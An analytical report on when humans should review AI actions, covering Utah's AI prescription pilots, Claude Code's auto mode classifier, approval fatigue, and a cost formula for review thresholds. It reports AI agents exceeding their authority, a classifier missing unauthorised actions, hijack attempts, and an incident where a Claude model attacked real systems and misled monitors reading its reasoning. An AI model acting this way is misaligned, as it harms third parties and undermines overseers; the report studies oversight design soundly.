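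This answer was good about the patients using the service in April but weaker about the later stages, because the contract doesn't define how much agreement counts as safe. The board still wanted the pilot halted in July, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). A working group of board members now meets regularly with the state to discuss proposed pilots. Utah has also brought in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

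Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low-risk, but she warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone planned. Utah moved from renewals to new prescriptions within a year and, by the state's figures, before Doctronic's AI had completed 600 renewals. The state's defence is that each contract covers one company and a defined set of tasks, but this doesn't limit how many pilots the state approves.

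Supporters argue that the alternative to an AI renewal is often no renewal. Doctronic notes in its proposal that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. Running out of blood pressure medicine can also harm a patient. The argument is strongest for patients who can't easily see a doctor, so the state should measure whether they are the ones using the service.

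Responsibility is another difficulty, because every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, even in the later stages, when it may have gone out without a doctor seeing it. This could make the doctor what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In Doctronic's contract, the licensing division agrees not to discipline doctors whose only role is to be the named prescriber, but patients can still sue.

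Utah may soon define review more strictly. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law of November 24 under which "meaningful review" requires a clinician to evaluate each output before it reaches the patient. Checking only samples, checking afterwards, or checking with too little time would not count. Both pilots meet this definition only in their first stage. Systems without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary state contract, and whoever controls them could face malpractice claims as a health care provider.

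### Returning to stricter review

If a good record justifies lighter review, a bad one should bring back strict review. The published rules provide for this only in part:

| Event | Nolla | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Severe adverse event | Report within 24 hours and return to full physician review | Report to the state, with no automatic return |
| Falling agreement with doctors | Blocks promotion, with no automatic return | No pass mark and no automatic return |
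| New model | No automatic return listed | No automatic return |

Nolla's rule also applies to critical system failures and data breaches. The state can require Doctronic to produce a plan to fix a breach of contract, or it can change or end the pilot, but only if officials decide to act.

A severe adverse event is a sensible trigger, but it works only after someone has been hurt and the company has found out. A limit on errors in the monthly sample could catch less serious failures. Suppose doctors check 100 prescriptions a month, and two or more errors restore full review. If the true error rate is 0.5%, this rule gives a false alarm in 9% of months. If the rate rises to 2%, the rule has a 60% chance of detecting the problem in any one month and an 84% chance within two months.

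Restoring prior approval whenever the company changes the model or adds a drug would let doctors catch the new version's mistakes sooner, before they reach patients. The company could then earn lighter review again with a new set of cases, and a minor update might need fewer cases than a new model.

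## Claude Code: human approval compared with an automated check

Anthropic has replaced most of the approval prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, with an automated check. Utah's pilots ease human review of an AI system once it has a good record. Anthropic instead tested people and the automated check on the same dangerous commands, and the check stopped far more of them.

### From approval prompts to auto mode

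Claude Code originally prompted users for approval before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these prompts. Anthropic was concerned about approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as requests accumulate.

Without an automated check, commands often ran with no check at all, because many users had found ways to avoid the approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

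Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, uses a classifier, a language model that judges a proposed action and allows or blocks it. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It works in five steps:

1. Claude Code immediately allows actions that only read data, routine edits within the project, and commands that match a narrow rule the user has set.
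2. For everything else, a fast first stage answers yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage objects, a second stage reasons about the same action and makes the final decision.
4. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user for permission.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

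The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations from this input so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision.

Adding the second stage reduces needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, and the two together missed 17%. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to collect twenty wrong blocks, so false alarms should rarely trigger the return to manual approval unless they cluster.

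The classifier never approves sending data such as code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own prohibitions.

Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later version made it the starting mode on every plan.

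### One dangerous command for each tester

For its experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

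The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
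| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the commands (89.6%). Adding a person to the classifier would have raised the detection rate by only 0.6 percentage points, while requiring a prompt for every action.

The testers also helped least where the classifier failed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed (13.6%), but they caught only 6. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise.

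The benefit of using both depends on which one makes the final decision. If a tester had made it for each command the classifier flagged, only the 137 commands (13%) that both rejected would have been stopped. A user in that position would probably do better than the testers did, because the prompts would be rare and come with a warning.

Still, an independent experiment suggests that people approve much of what a model flags. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. In one group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. The 44 participants in that group still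 approved 46% of the overreaching actions. They did no better than a group that was asked to approve or reject each of the 18 actions.

This is a weakness of the fourth step of auto mode, where the agent may ask the user to permit an action the classifier blocked. The ban on sending data outside is stronger because the user can't lift it by approving a prompt.

### Were the testers unusually careless?

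The testers were in a poor position to notice danger. They were working on unfamiliar code, had nothing of their own to lose, and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably look more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

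Yan's results show that people can do much better under other conditions. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. The figure would be 68% without one action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved and few people would mind. These participants read short descriptions in plain language during a session of about 11 minutes, and they should have refused more than a third of the actions they saw. A Claude Code user reads technical commands, sometimes for hours, and hardly any of them are dangerous.

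The two experiments measured different things, as one involved an unrequested $12 insurance policy and the other involved dangerous commands. But they suggest that the 13.6% catch rate is a poor estimate for reviewers in general. The evidence that the classifier outperforms people is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of its lead, because people would have to catch more than six times as many commands to match it.

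The results also call for caution because Anthropic ran the study on its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that can work longer without interruption. It used an outside vendor and did not tell the testers the study's purpose, which guards against some kinds of bias. But its account does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't check whether they happened to suit the classifier's rules.

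The independent developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of a separate result, in which none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded. Those attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If each scenario counts once, zero successes is consistent with an attack success rate of up to about 4%.

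### Approval fatigue

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but the drop could also be partly due to testers who clicked through prompts quickly being more likely to reach 50. Anthropic doesn't report how the researchers chose when the dangerous command appeared, so we can't separate the two explanations.

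Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because the testers missed about 83% of the commands even when they had seen few prompts. Some testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such a habit among 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully may therefore still approve commands without close review, even though a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code.

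Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Awareness may not be the cause. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, although the gap remained when they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported, and approving a harmless action at a glance can be sensible. Quick approval is harder to defend for passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% often let agents read without close review.

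The habit may also grow over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents in public software projects. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%.

Better code from the agents could explain both changes, and the study had no direct measure of quality. That explanation is somewhat less likely because approval rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date, and because approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habit is the more likely cause but say they cannot establish it.

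Software can turn approvals given out of fatigue into lasting permissions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond to permission requests. They advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect only fatigue. A "don't ask again" button treats approval as a stable preference, and so does AURA's memory of past approvals. Auto mode partly corrects for this by suspending a user's broadest permission rules while it is on.

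*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that sending that reviewer more actions can make the outcome less safe. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, but the testers' decline from 17% to 5% is the kind of effect the model assumes, and a review threshold has to allow for it.

Fewer approvals do not necessarily mean less supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from human-in-the-loop towards human-on-the-loop supervision.

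### Reviewing plans instead of commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic interprets the contrast as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex.

The 97% is weak evidence by itself. Like a low override rate, it could mean either that most commands are harmless or that users approve them without checking.

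The 39% is better evidence that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they notice danger in them. A user may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong software library or leaves out a feature. Anthropic could compare the two kinds of review fairly by repeating its experiment with one dangerous step hidden in a plan.

Plan review is likely to work better, because a plan describes the work in ordinary language and the user has to judge it only once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents ask for approval. It finds that plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information, while the usual prompt, a single line with a raw command, gives the least.

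Uninformative prompts appear in real accidents too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not make the command's effect clear. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cover only cases of damage, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented it.

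In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review.

A plan can't replace checks on individual actions, however, because it leaves out details. Suppose a user approves a plan to "remove old test data", and the agent then deletes a colleague's data as well. The plan was reasonable, and the mistake appears only in the command. The user could decide what they want by approving the plan, and a classifier could do the repetitive work of comparing each command with it. The classifier could catch this mistake only if the plan specified whose data the agent may delete.

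### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

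Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained unrequested harm with a severity of 7 or more, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every level of severity it tested.

The comparison has the advantage of using real work, but users chose their own mode. Auto mode was not yet the default in those months, so everyone using it had opted in. If developers preferred manual approval for risky work on live systems, manual sessions would contain more severe harm even if the two modes were equally safe. Some developers do have this preference. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, Chad Kunsman of the payroll company Gusto describes switching to checking each action by hand when working on production infrastructure.

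The percentages also refer to flagged sessions, not to all sessions. An invented example shows how this could reverse the result:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 100 | 300 |
| Share of flagged sessions with severe unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Sessions with severe unrequested harm | About 6 | About 7 |

In this example, auto mode looks safer among flagged sessions but does slightly more harm overall, because the safety systems flag more of its sessions. Other differences could make auto mode look worse than it is. According to Vorwerck, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, so its sessions may contain more actions, and each action is another chance to do harm.

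The usage data are therefore consistent with the experiment but add little evidence. Anthropic could get a much clearer answer by randomly assigning the mode to volunteers and comparing harm across all their sessions.

### Why a stress test found 81% of risky actions missed

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich, seems to contradict Anthropic's figures. In spring 2026, the researchers gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%). The classifier missed 70% even of the unauthorised actions that it judged. Auto mode also blocked 20% of the authorised actions, a far higher share than in Anthropic's tests.

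The requests were for routine maintenance tasks, such as cancelling computing jobs or deleting old files. Ji and colleagues varied how specific each request was, how many items it could cover and how much was at stake. One request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and a vaguer version referred only to stale jobs in a range of tickets. An answer key listed exactly which jobs the agent was allowed to cancel.

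The stress test's design explains most of the difference between its result and the 11% that the classifier missed in the experiment with testers. In that experiment, the command was clearly dangerous from its text alone. In the stress test, the permitted and forbidden targets were very similar. A command that cancels a colleague's job looks just like one that cancels the user's own, and is wrong only because the job belongs to someone else. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rate with the 17% that Anthropic measured on real actions. The 17% is also imprecise, because with only 52 actions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

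Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later tested this explanation directly in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of three coding agents. The agents' classifiers missed 54% of the unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

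The researchers then added the missing rules to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain person. When Claude Code's classifier judged the same actions again, its miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of authorised actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. (The starting figure differs from 54% because the classifier's decisions vary. In three rounds it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.)

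Using a stronger model was much less effective. It cut Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1 of the 24, but only because the model refused to give a final judgement and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Clear limits also improve the agent's own behaviour. When Yang and colleagues reran the full tasks with the rules included, none of the three agents attempted an unauthorised action in 384 runs. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) removed the stated limits from tasks, and the share of runs in which Claude Code exceeded its authority rose from 0% to 17.1%.

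The table lists the rates at which Claude Code's automated check missed actions it should have stopped. One comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that tested the classifier before and after Anthropic improved it.

| Test | Actions that should have been blocked | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment with testers | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic's record of real sessions | 52 actions beyond the user's instructions | 17% |
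| Apollo Research | Deliberately difficult cases | 12%, later 7% |
| Ji and colleagues | 142 actions after ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 24 actions after the same ambiguous requests | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | The same 24 actions, judged again | 8% |

The classifier's detection rate varies between tests, so a company should use the numbers from the test that most resembles its own work. If its staff give vague instructions on systems they share with colleagues, the 81% and 54% are more relevant than the 11%.

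The 8% is probably too optimistic for ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues took complete and correct limits from the answer key, and real users will forget some. A team could write down its permanent limits once, such as "never change anything that belongs to another team", and have the agent ask when a request leaves the scope unclear.

Answering that question is also a better use of a person's attention than reviewing a stream of commands. The user who wrote "cancel my stale jobs" knows which jobs are theirs, while the classifier may have no way to find out. People might therefore do better than the classifier on such requests, but neither study tested human reviewers on them. The approval prompt would also need to show who owns each job.

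### Where a person should still review

Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In an earlier article, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action.

This advice concerns careful review, whereas the experiment in which Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands measured routine approval. Someone who reviews a planned change to a live database knows the system, expects danger and sees few other requests that hour. The testers had none of these advantages. Anthropic has published no detection rate for careful review.

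Some Claude Code customers keep people involved when an action affects someone else. Vorwerck writes that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all coding but reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Singapore's framework also suggests a human checkpoint before an agent sends a message.

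A company that relies on careful review can use test requests like Anthropic's to measure how many dangerous commands its own engineers stop. Their approval is valuable if they stop nine in ten, but if they stop only one in ten, it gives very little protection and the company needs firmer limits on what the agent can do.

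## Calculating where the review threshold should sit

A company that has measured how many harmful actions its reviewers stop can calculate how risky an action must be before review is worth the cost. The calculation uses six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the action is harmful |
| L | Loss if a harmful action goes ahead |
| d | Detection rate, the share of harmful actions that review stops |
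| c | Cost of one review |
| f | Chance that the reviewer blocks a harmless action |
| B | Cost of blocking a harmless action |

Without review, the expected loss is pL. With review, the company always pays c. It still loses L if the action is harmful and the reviewer misses it, which has a chance of p(1 − d). It also pays B if the reviewer blocks a harmless action, which has a chance of (1 − p)f. The expected cost of a reviewed action is therefore

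c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fB

Review pays when this is less than pL. Rearranging the inequality gives the review threshold:

p > (c + fB) ÷ (dL + fB)

The threshold should be higher when reviews or wrongly blocked actions cost more, and lower when potential losses are larger or reviewers are more accurate. If the reviewer never blocks a harmless action, review is worthwhile when the expected loss, pL, exceeds c ÷ d, where p is the probability that the action is harmful, L is the resulting loss, c is the cost of a review, and d is the probability that the reviewer catches a harmful action.

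### Where the rule comes from

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when a program that classifies images or text should pass an uncertain case to someone else instead of guessing. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule with the cost of an error set to 1. If passing a case on costs 0.2, the program should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. With a perfect reviewer (d = 1 and f = 0), the threshold formula becomes p > c ÷ L, which is Chow's rule with costs in dollars.

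*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied similar reasoning to software that acts for a user. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read emails and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was intermediate, and opened the calendar when it was high. Horvitz's calculation included the burden of interrupting the user, which c represents here.

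In later research on "learning to defer", a system learns which cases to hand to a person. The training accounts for human mistakes, which the threshold formula represents with d and f.

### How much depends on the detection rate

Suppose a review costs $2 (two minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour), a harmful action costs $10,000, and reviewers never block a harmless action. Unlike these assumptions, the detection rates come from Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code.

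| Reviewer | Detection rate | Review pays if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 13.6% | 1 in 680 |
| Classifier alone | 89% | 1 in 4,450 |
| Person after the classifier | 5.2% (6 of the 116 commands it missed) | 1 in 260 |

The classifier is worth using on much safer actions because each check prevents more harm. Its true threshold is even lower because an automated check costs far less than $2. If each check cost 1 cent and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions at $5 each, it would be worth using on any action with more than about a 1 in 300,000 chance of causing harm. Wrong blocks would then cost the company twice as much as running the classifier.

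A person who reviews the actions a classifier allows stops a smaller share of the harmful ones and has fewer to find. If 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, about 1 in 9,000 of those the classifier allows is harmful, far below the 1 in 260 that would justify a $2 review. The review would be worth its cost only if at least about 1 in 29 actions were harmful before the classifier checked them.

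Human reviewers can also block harmless actions by mistake. If a reviewer working alone blocked 2% of harmless actions and each block cost $50, the threshold would rise from 1 in 680 to about 1 in 450. A company can reduce this cost by letting reviewers correct an action instead of rejecting it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents has a mode that lets a person change an action's details before it runs.

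The formula can also help decide how thorough a review should be. Suppose a careful review costs $20 and stops 90% of harmful actions. It saves more than it costs when the chance of harm is above 1 in 450. For an action with a 1 in 100 chance of harm, the careful review saves a net $70 on average, compared with $11.60 for the quick review. With these numbers, the company should use the careful review when the chance of harm exceeds about 1 in 424, and the quick one when it is between 1 in 680 and 1 in 424.

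### Review as a limited budget

The formula assumes that reviews are independent, but each review leaves the reviewer with less attention for the next. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' detection rate fell from about 17% to about 5% as they saw more prompts.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions with a total expected loss of $1,000, and the riskiest ten account for 80% of it.

| | Review the riskiest 10 | Review all 100 |
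|---|---|---|
| Share of expected loss reviewed | 80% (assumed) | 100% |
| Detection rate | 17% (measured early in sessions) | 11% (assumed average, halfway between 17% and 5%) |
| Share of expected loss averted | 13.6% | 11% |
| Loss averted | $136 | $110 |
| Cost at $2 a review (assumed) | $20 | $200 |

Reviewing everything costs ten times as much and prevents less harm. (The 13.6% matches the testers' overall detection rate by coincidence.)

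The result depends on how well the company can identify the riskiest actions. If the ten it picks account for less than about 65% of the expected loss, reviewing all 100 prevents more harm, though it costs $180 more. A better risk score therefore lets each human review prevent more harm.

Fatigue also adds to the cost of each request. If the detection rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over 100 requests, each request lowers it by about 0.12 percentage points. One needless request just before the ten risky ones would then add about $1 of expected loss, raising its total cost from $2 to $3.

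*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates this trade-off with 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, after which the detection rate falls by two percentage points per request, to a minimum of 20%. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best result came from sending only the riskiest 64% of actions, which let 42% through. When the reviewer's detection rate began to fall after 50 requests instead of 25, the best share to send rose to 72%.

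These percentages depend on an assumed fatigue curve, but a company that measured its own reviewers' fatigue could find its best threshold the same way.

A fixed threshold may also become wrong as the reviewer tires. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accounts for how many cases a person has already handled. It can send a hard case to a fresh expert but leave a similar one to the AI when the expert is tired. In tests with simulated experts, it was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance. For an agent's approval requests, a company could raise the threshold as the reviewer tires, or hold risky actions until someone else is available.

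When several agents rely on one person, answering one request delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can either search for missing information or ask for it. In one example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, but its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third agent also needs help and cannot find its answer by searching, the person should answer B first, because A's agent may well solve its own problem and free the person for the third task.

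A priority score based on each task alone can't produce both results. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, their method cut the average penalty, which included delays, searches and interruptions, by 18–31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The researchers assume the person's answers are always correct, so the results measure the value of good scheduling but not the effect of careless approval.

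### Turning scores into probabilities

A framework's score can't serve as p in the formula until a company has calibrated it, meaning that it has matched scores to how often harm actually occurs. An AURA score of 58 doesn't mean a 58% chance of harm. A company can calibrate a score from its own records:

1. Record each action's score before the action runs, along with the versions of the agent and the scorer.
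2. Record which actions caused harm, and have people inspect a random sample of the others, since some damage goes unnoticed.
3. Have a second person judge the actions that reviewers blocked, because a blocked action has no outcome to record.
4. Group the actions by score and calculate the share of each group that was harmful.
5. Check those shares against later actions, and repeat the process after a change of model, tools or tasks.

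Suppose a company does this for 25,000 actions, and a harmful action costs it $10,000:

| Score | Actions | Harmful | Observed rate | Above 1 in 680? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | 20,000 | 4 | 1 in 5,000 | No |
| 30 to 60 | 4,000 | 8 | 1 in 500 | Yes |
| Above 60 | 1,000 | 20 | 1 in 50 | Yes |

In this example a person should review the middle group too, although under AURA's sample bands it would only get a safeguard. But with only eight harmful actions as evidence, the true rate in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 1,160 to 1 in 250, so the company can't yet be confident that review is worthwhile there. Establishing a low rate takes even more data. By the calculation used for Utah's pilots, the company would need about 13,350 actions without any harm to show that the rate is below 1 in 4,450.

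Many scores also mix likelihood with severity. For these scores, a company can record the average loss per action in each group, instead of the share of harmful actions, and compare it with the cost of a review divided by the detection rate (c ÷ d). If a review costs $2 and the detection rate is 13.6%, review pays when the average loss exceeds $14.71 per action.

A single threshold may not suit every type of action. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on image classification, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A scorer might likewise underestimate the danger of deletions and overestimate that of emails. Calibrating deletions and emails separately would correct this if the company had enough records of each.

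### Can an agent decide when to ask?

A company might skip the risk score and tell the agent to ask whenever it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested how well language models make this decision. They used records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each of eight models predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. The prompt stated how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases, so the models had a probability to work with.

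The models had very different thresholds. GPT-5-mini passed on half of its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while Llama 4 Maverick did so at 92%. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. Two companies could therefore give the same instruction to different models and get very different amounts of review.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking, so a model should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/4 = 75%. The table lists how often two models made the right choice.

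| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Costs stated | 75.8% | 63.9% |
| More reasoning | 73.2% | 61.9% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 87.1% | 78.8% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation raised its score to 100%, even on a type of decision it had not trained on. But when the researchers removed the stated accuracy from the prompt, the score fell to about 84% because the model made up a figure. Although the models tested are no longer the best available, the problem is general. A model can easily learn the arithmetic, but the result is useful only if the probability used in it is reliable.

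The problem is worse for rare harms. Suppose an agent reports 99.9% confidence that an action is safe, when the true probability is 99.5%. Its estimated chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, below the review threshold of 1 in 680, but the true chance is 1 in 200. An error of 0.4 percentage points therefore cancels a review that would have been worthwhile. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which derives a threshold for when a weaker model should hand its work to a stronger one, likewise finds that the method's success depends on calibration.

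An agent may also fail to notice that it needs to ask something. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured essential information in 300 programming and database tasks. With full information, four leading models of early 2026 completed 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing information, they completed 4–24%.

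Many of the gaps became clear only during the work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A company that checks for unclear instructions only before the agent starts would therefore miss most of these gaps.

### When the stated context is false

Even a well-calibrated score can be wrong if the scorer misunderstands where the agent is working. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

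In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.

In a true simulation, an attack causes no real loss, so L is 0 and review is never worth its cost. But if there is a 1% chance that the test machine is connected to the internet, and a real attack would cost $1 million, the expected loss from an attack is $10,000. Attacks are also likely, because attacking is the agent's task. A small doubt about whether the test is really a simulation can therefore justify review that the formula would rule out with L set to 0.

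A reviewer who relies on the agent's account may make the same mistake as the agent. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught three of the incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Claude Code's auto mode classifier, which isn't given the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three.

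Correcting the context helps some models more than others. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clues that the attack was unauthorised. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

A company should therefore check for itself the facts behind L. Before each test, an engineer could try to reach a public website from the agent's machine. It is better still to block the connection in a way the agent can't control. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

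### When a fixed limit is better

The threshold formula compares review with no review, but it doesn't determine whether an action should happen at all. Suppose an action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss, which is an expected loss of $100. If a $2 review stops 13.6% of harmful actions, it averts $13.60 of that expected loss and is worth doing. But an expected loss of $86.40 remains, so if the action is worth only $50 to the company, the agent shouldn't take it even with approval. A company that could not survive a $10 million loss has reason to forbid the action even if it is worth more than the remaining expected loss.

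If nobody can put an upper limit on the loss, the formula's threshold approaches zero and every action requires review. Reviewers then tire and become less effective, so the company needs a limit that doesn't depend on their attention, such as removing the agent's permission.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines the two approaches. An agent must ask for approval if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set budget. The last two conditions still work when the agent is overconfident. The irreversibility condition would need narrowing in practice, as would Singapore's checkpoint for irreversible actions.

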